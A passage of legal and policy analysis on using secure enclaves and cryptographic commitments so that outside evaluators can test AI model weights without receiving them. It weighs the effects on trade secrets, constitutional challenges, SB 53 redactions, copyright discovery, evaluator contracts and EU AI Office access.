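An evaluator that never receives the weights cannot leak them, so these methods weaken the objection that outside testing endangers trade secrets. Running the weights only in encrypted hardware would also help a developer show that it took reasonable measures to protect them. A law requiring such a test would be hard to challenge as a taking, because competitors would learn little from the result. The law could still be challenged as compelled speech if it made developers publish the result, although a count of dangerous answers looks more factual than a company's opinion of its own risks.

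Commitments could also make redactions easier to police. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted version of a safety framework for five years. If they also had to publish a commitment to it, the attorney general could later check that nobody had altered the text.

Copyright owners would gain less from these methods. An author's expert could search training data inside a secure enclave instead of in the locked rooms that courts now use, but the developer might load an incomplete copy of the data. The expert could not confirm that the model was trained on that data and no other until proofs of training work at full scale.

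The developer and the evaluator still need a contract to settle who chooses the questions, who receives the result and whether the evaluator may publish it. The result from an enclave will be accurate even if it embarrasses the developer, but a developer who can veto publication can still keep it from the public.

Developers might use these methods to resist broader inspection. European officials can request only information that is "strictly necessary", and a developer could argue that the AI Office does not need direct access to the weights if an enclave can run the test. That argument would be fair for a test that counts a model's dangerous answers, but poor after an incident such as the Hugging Face hack, when investigators need logs, internal messages and interviews with staff.
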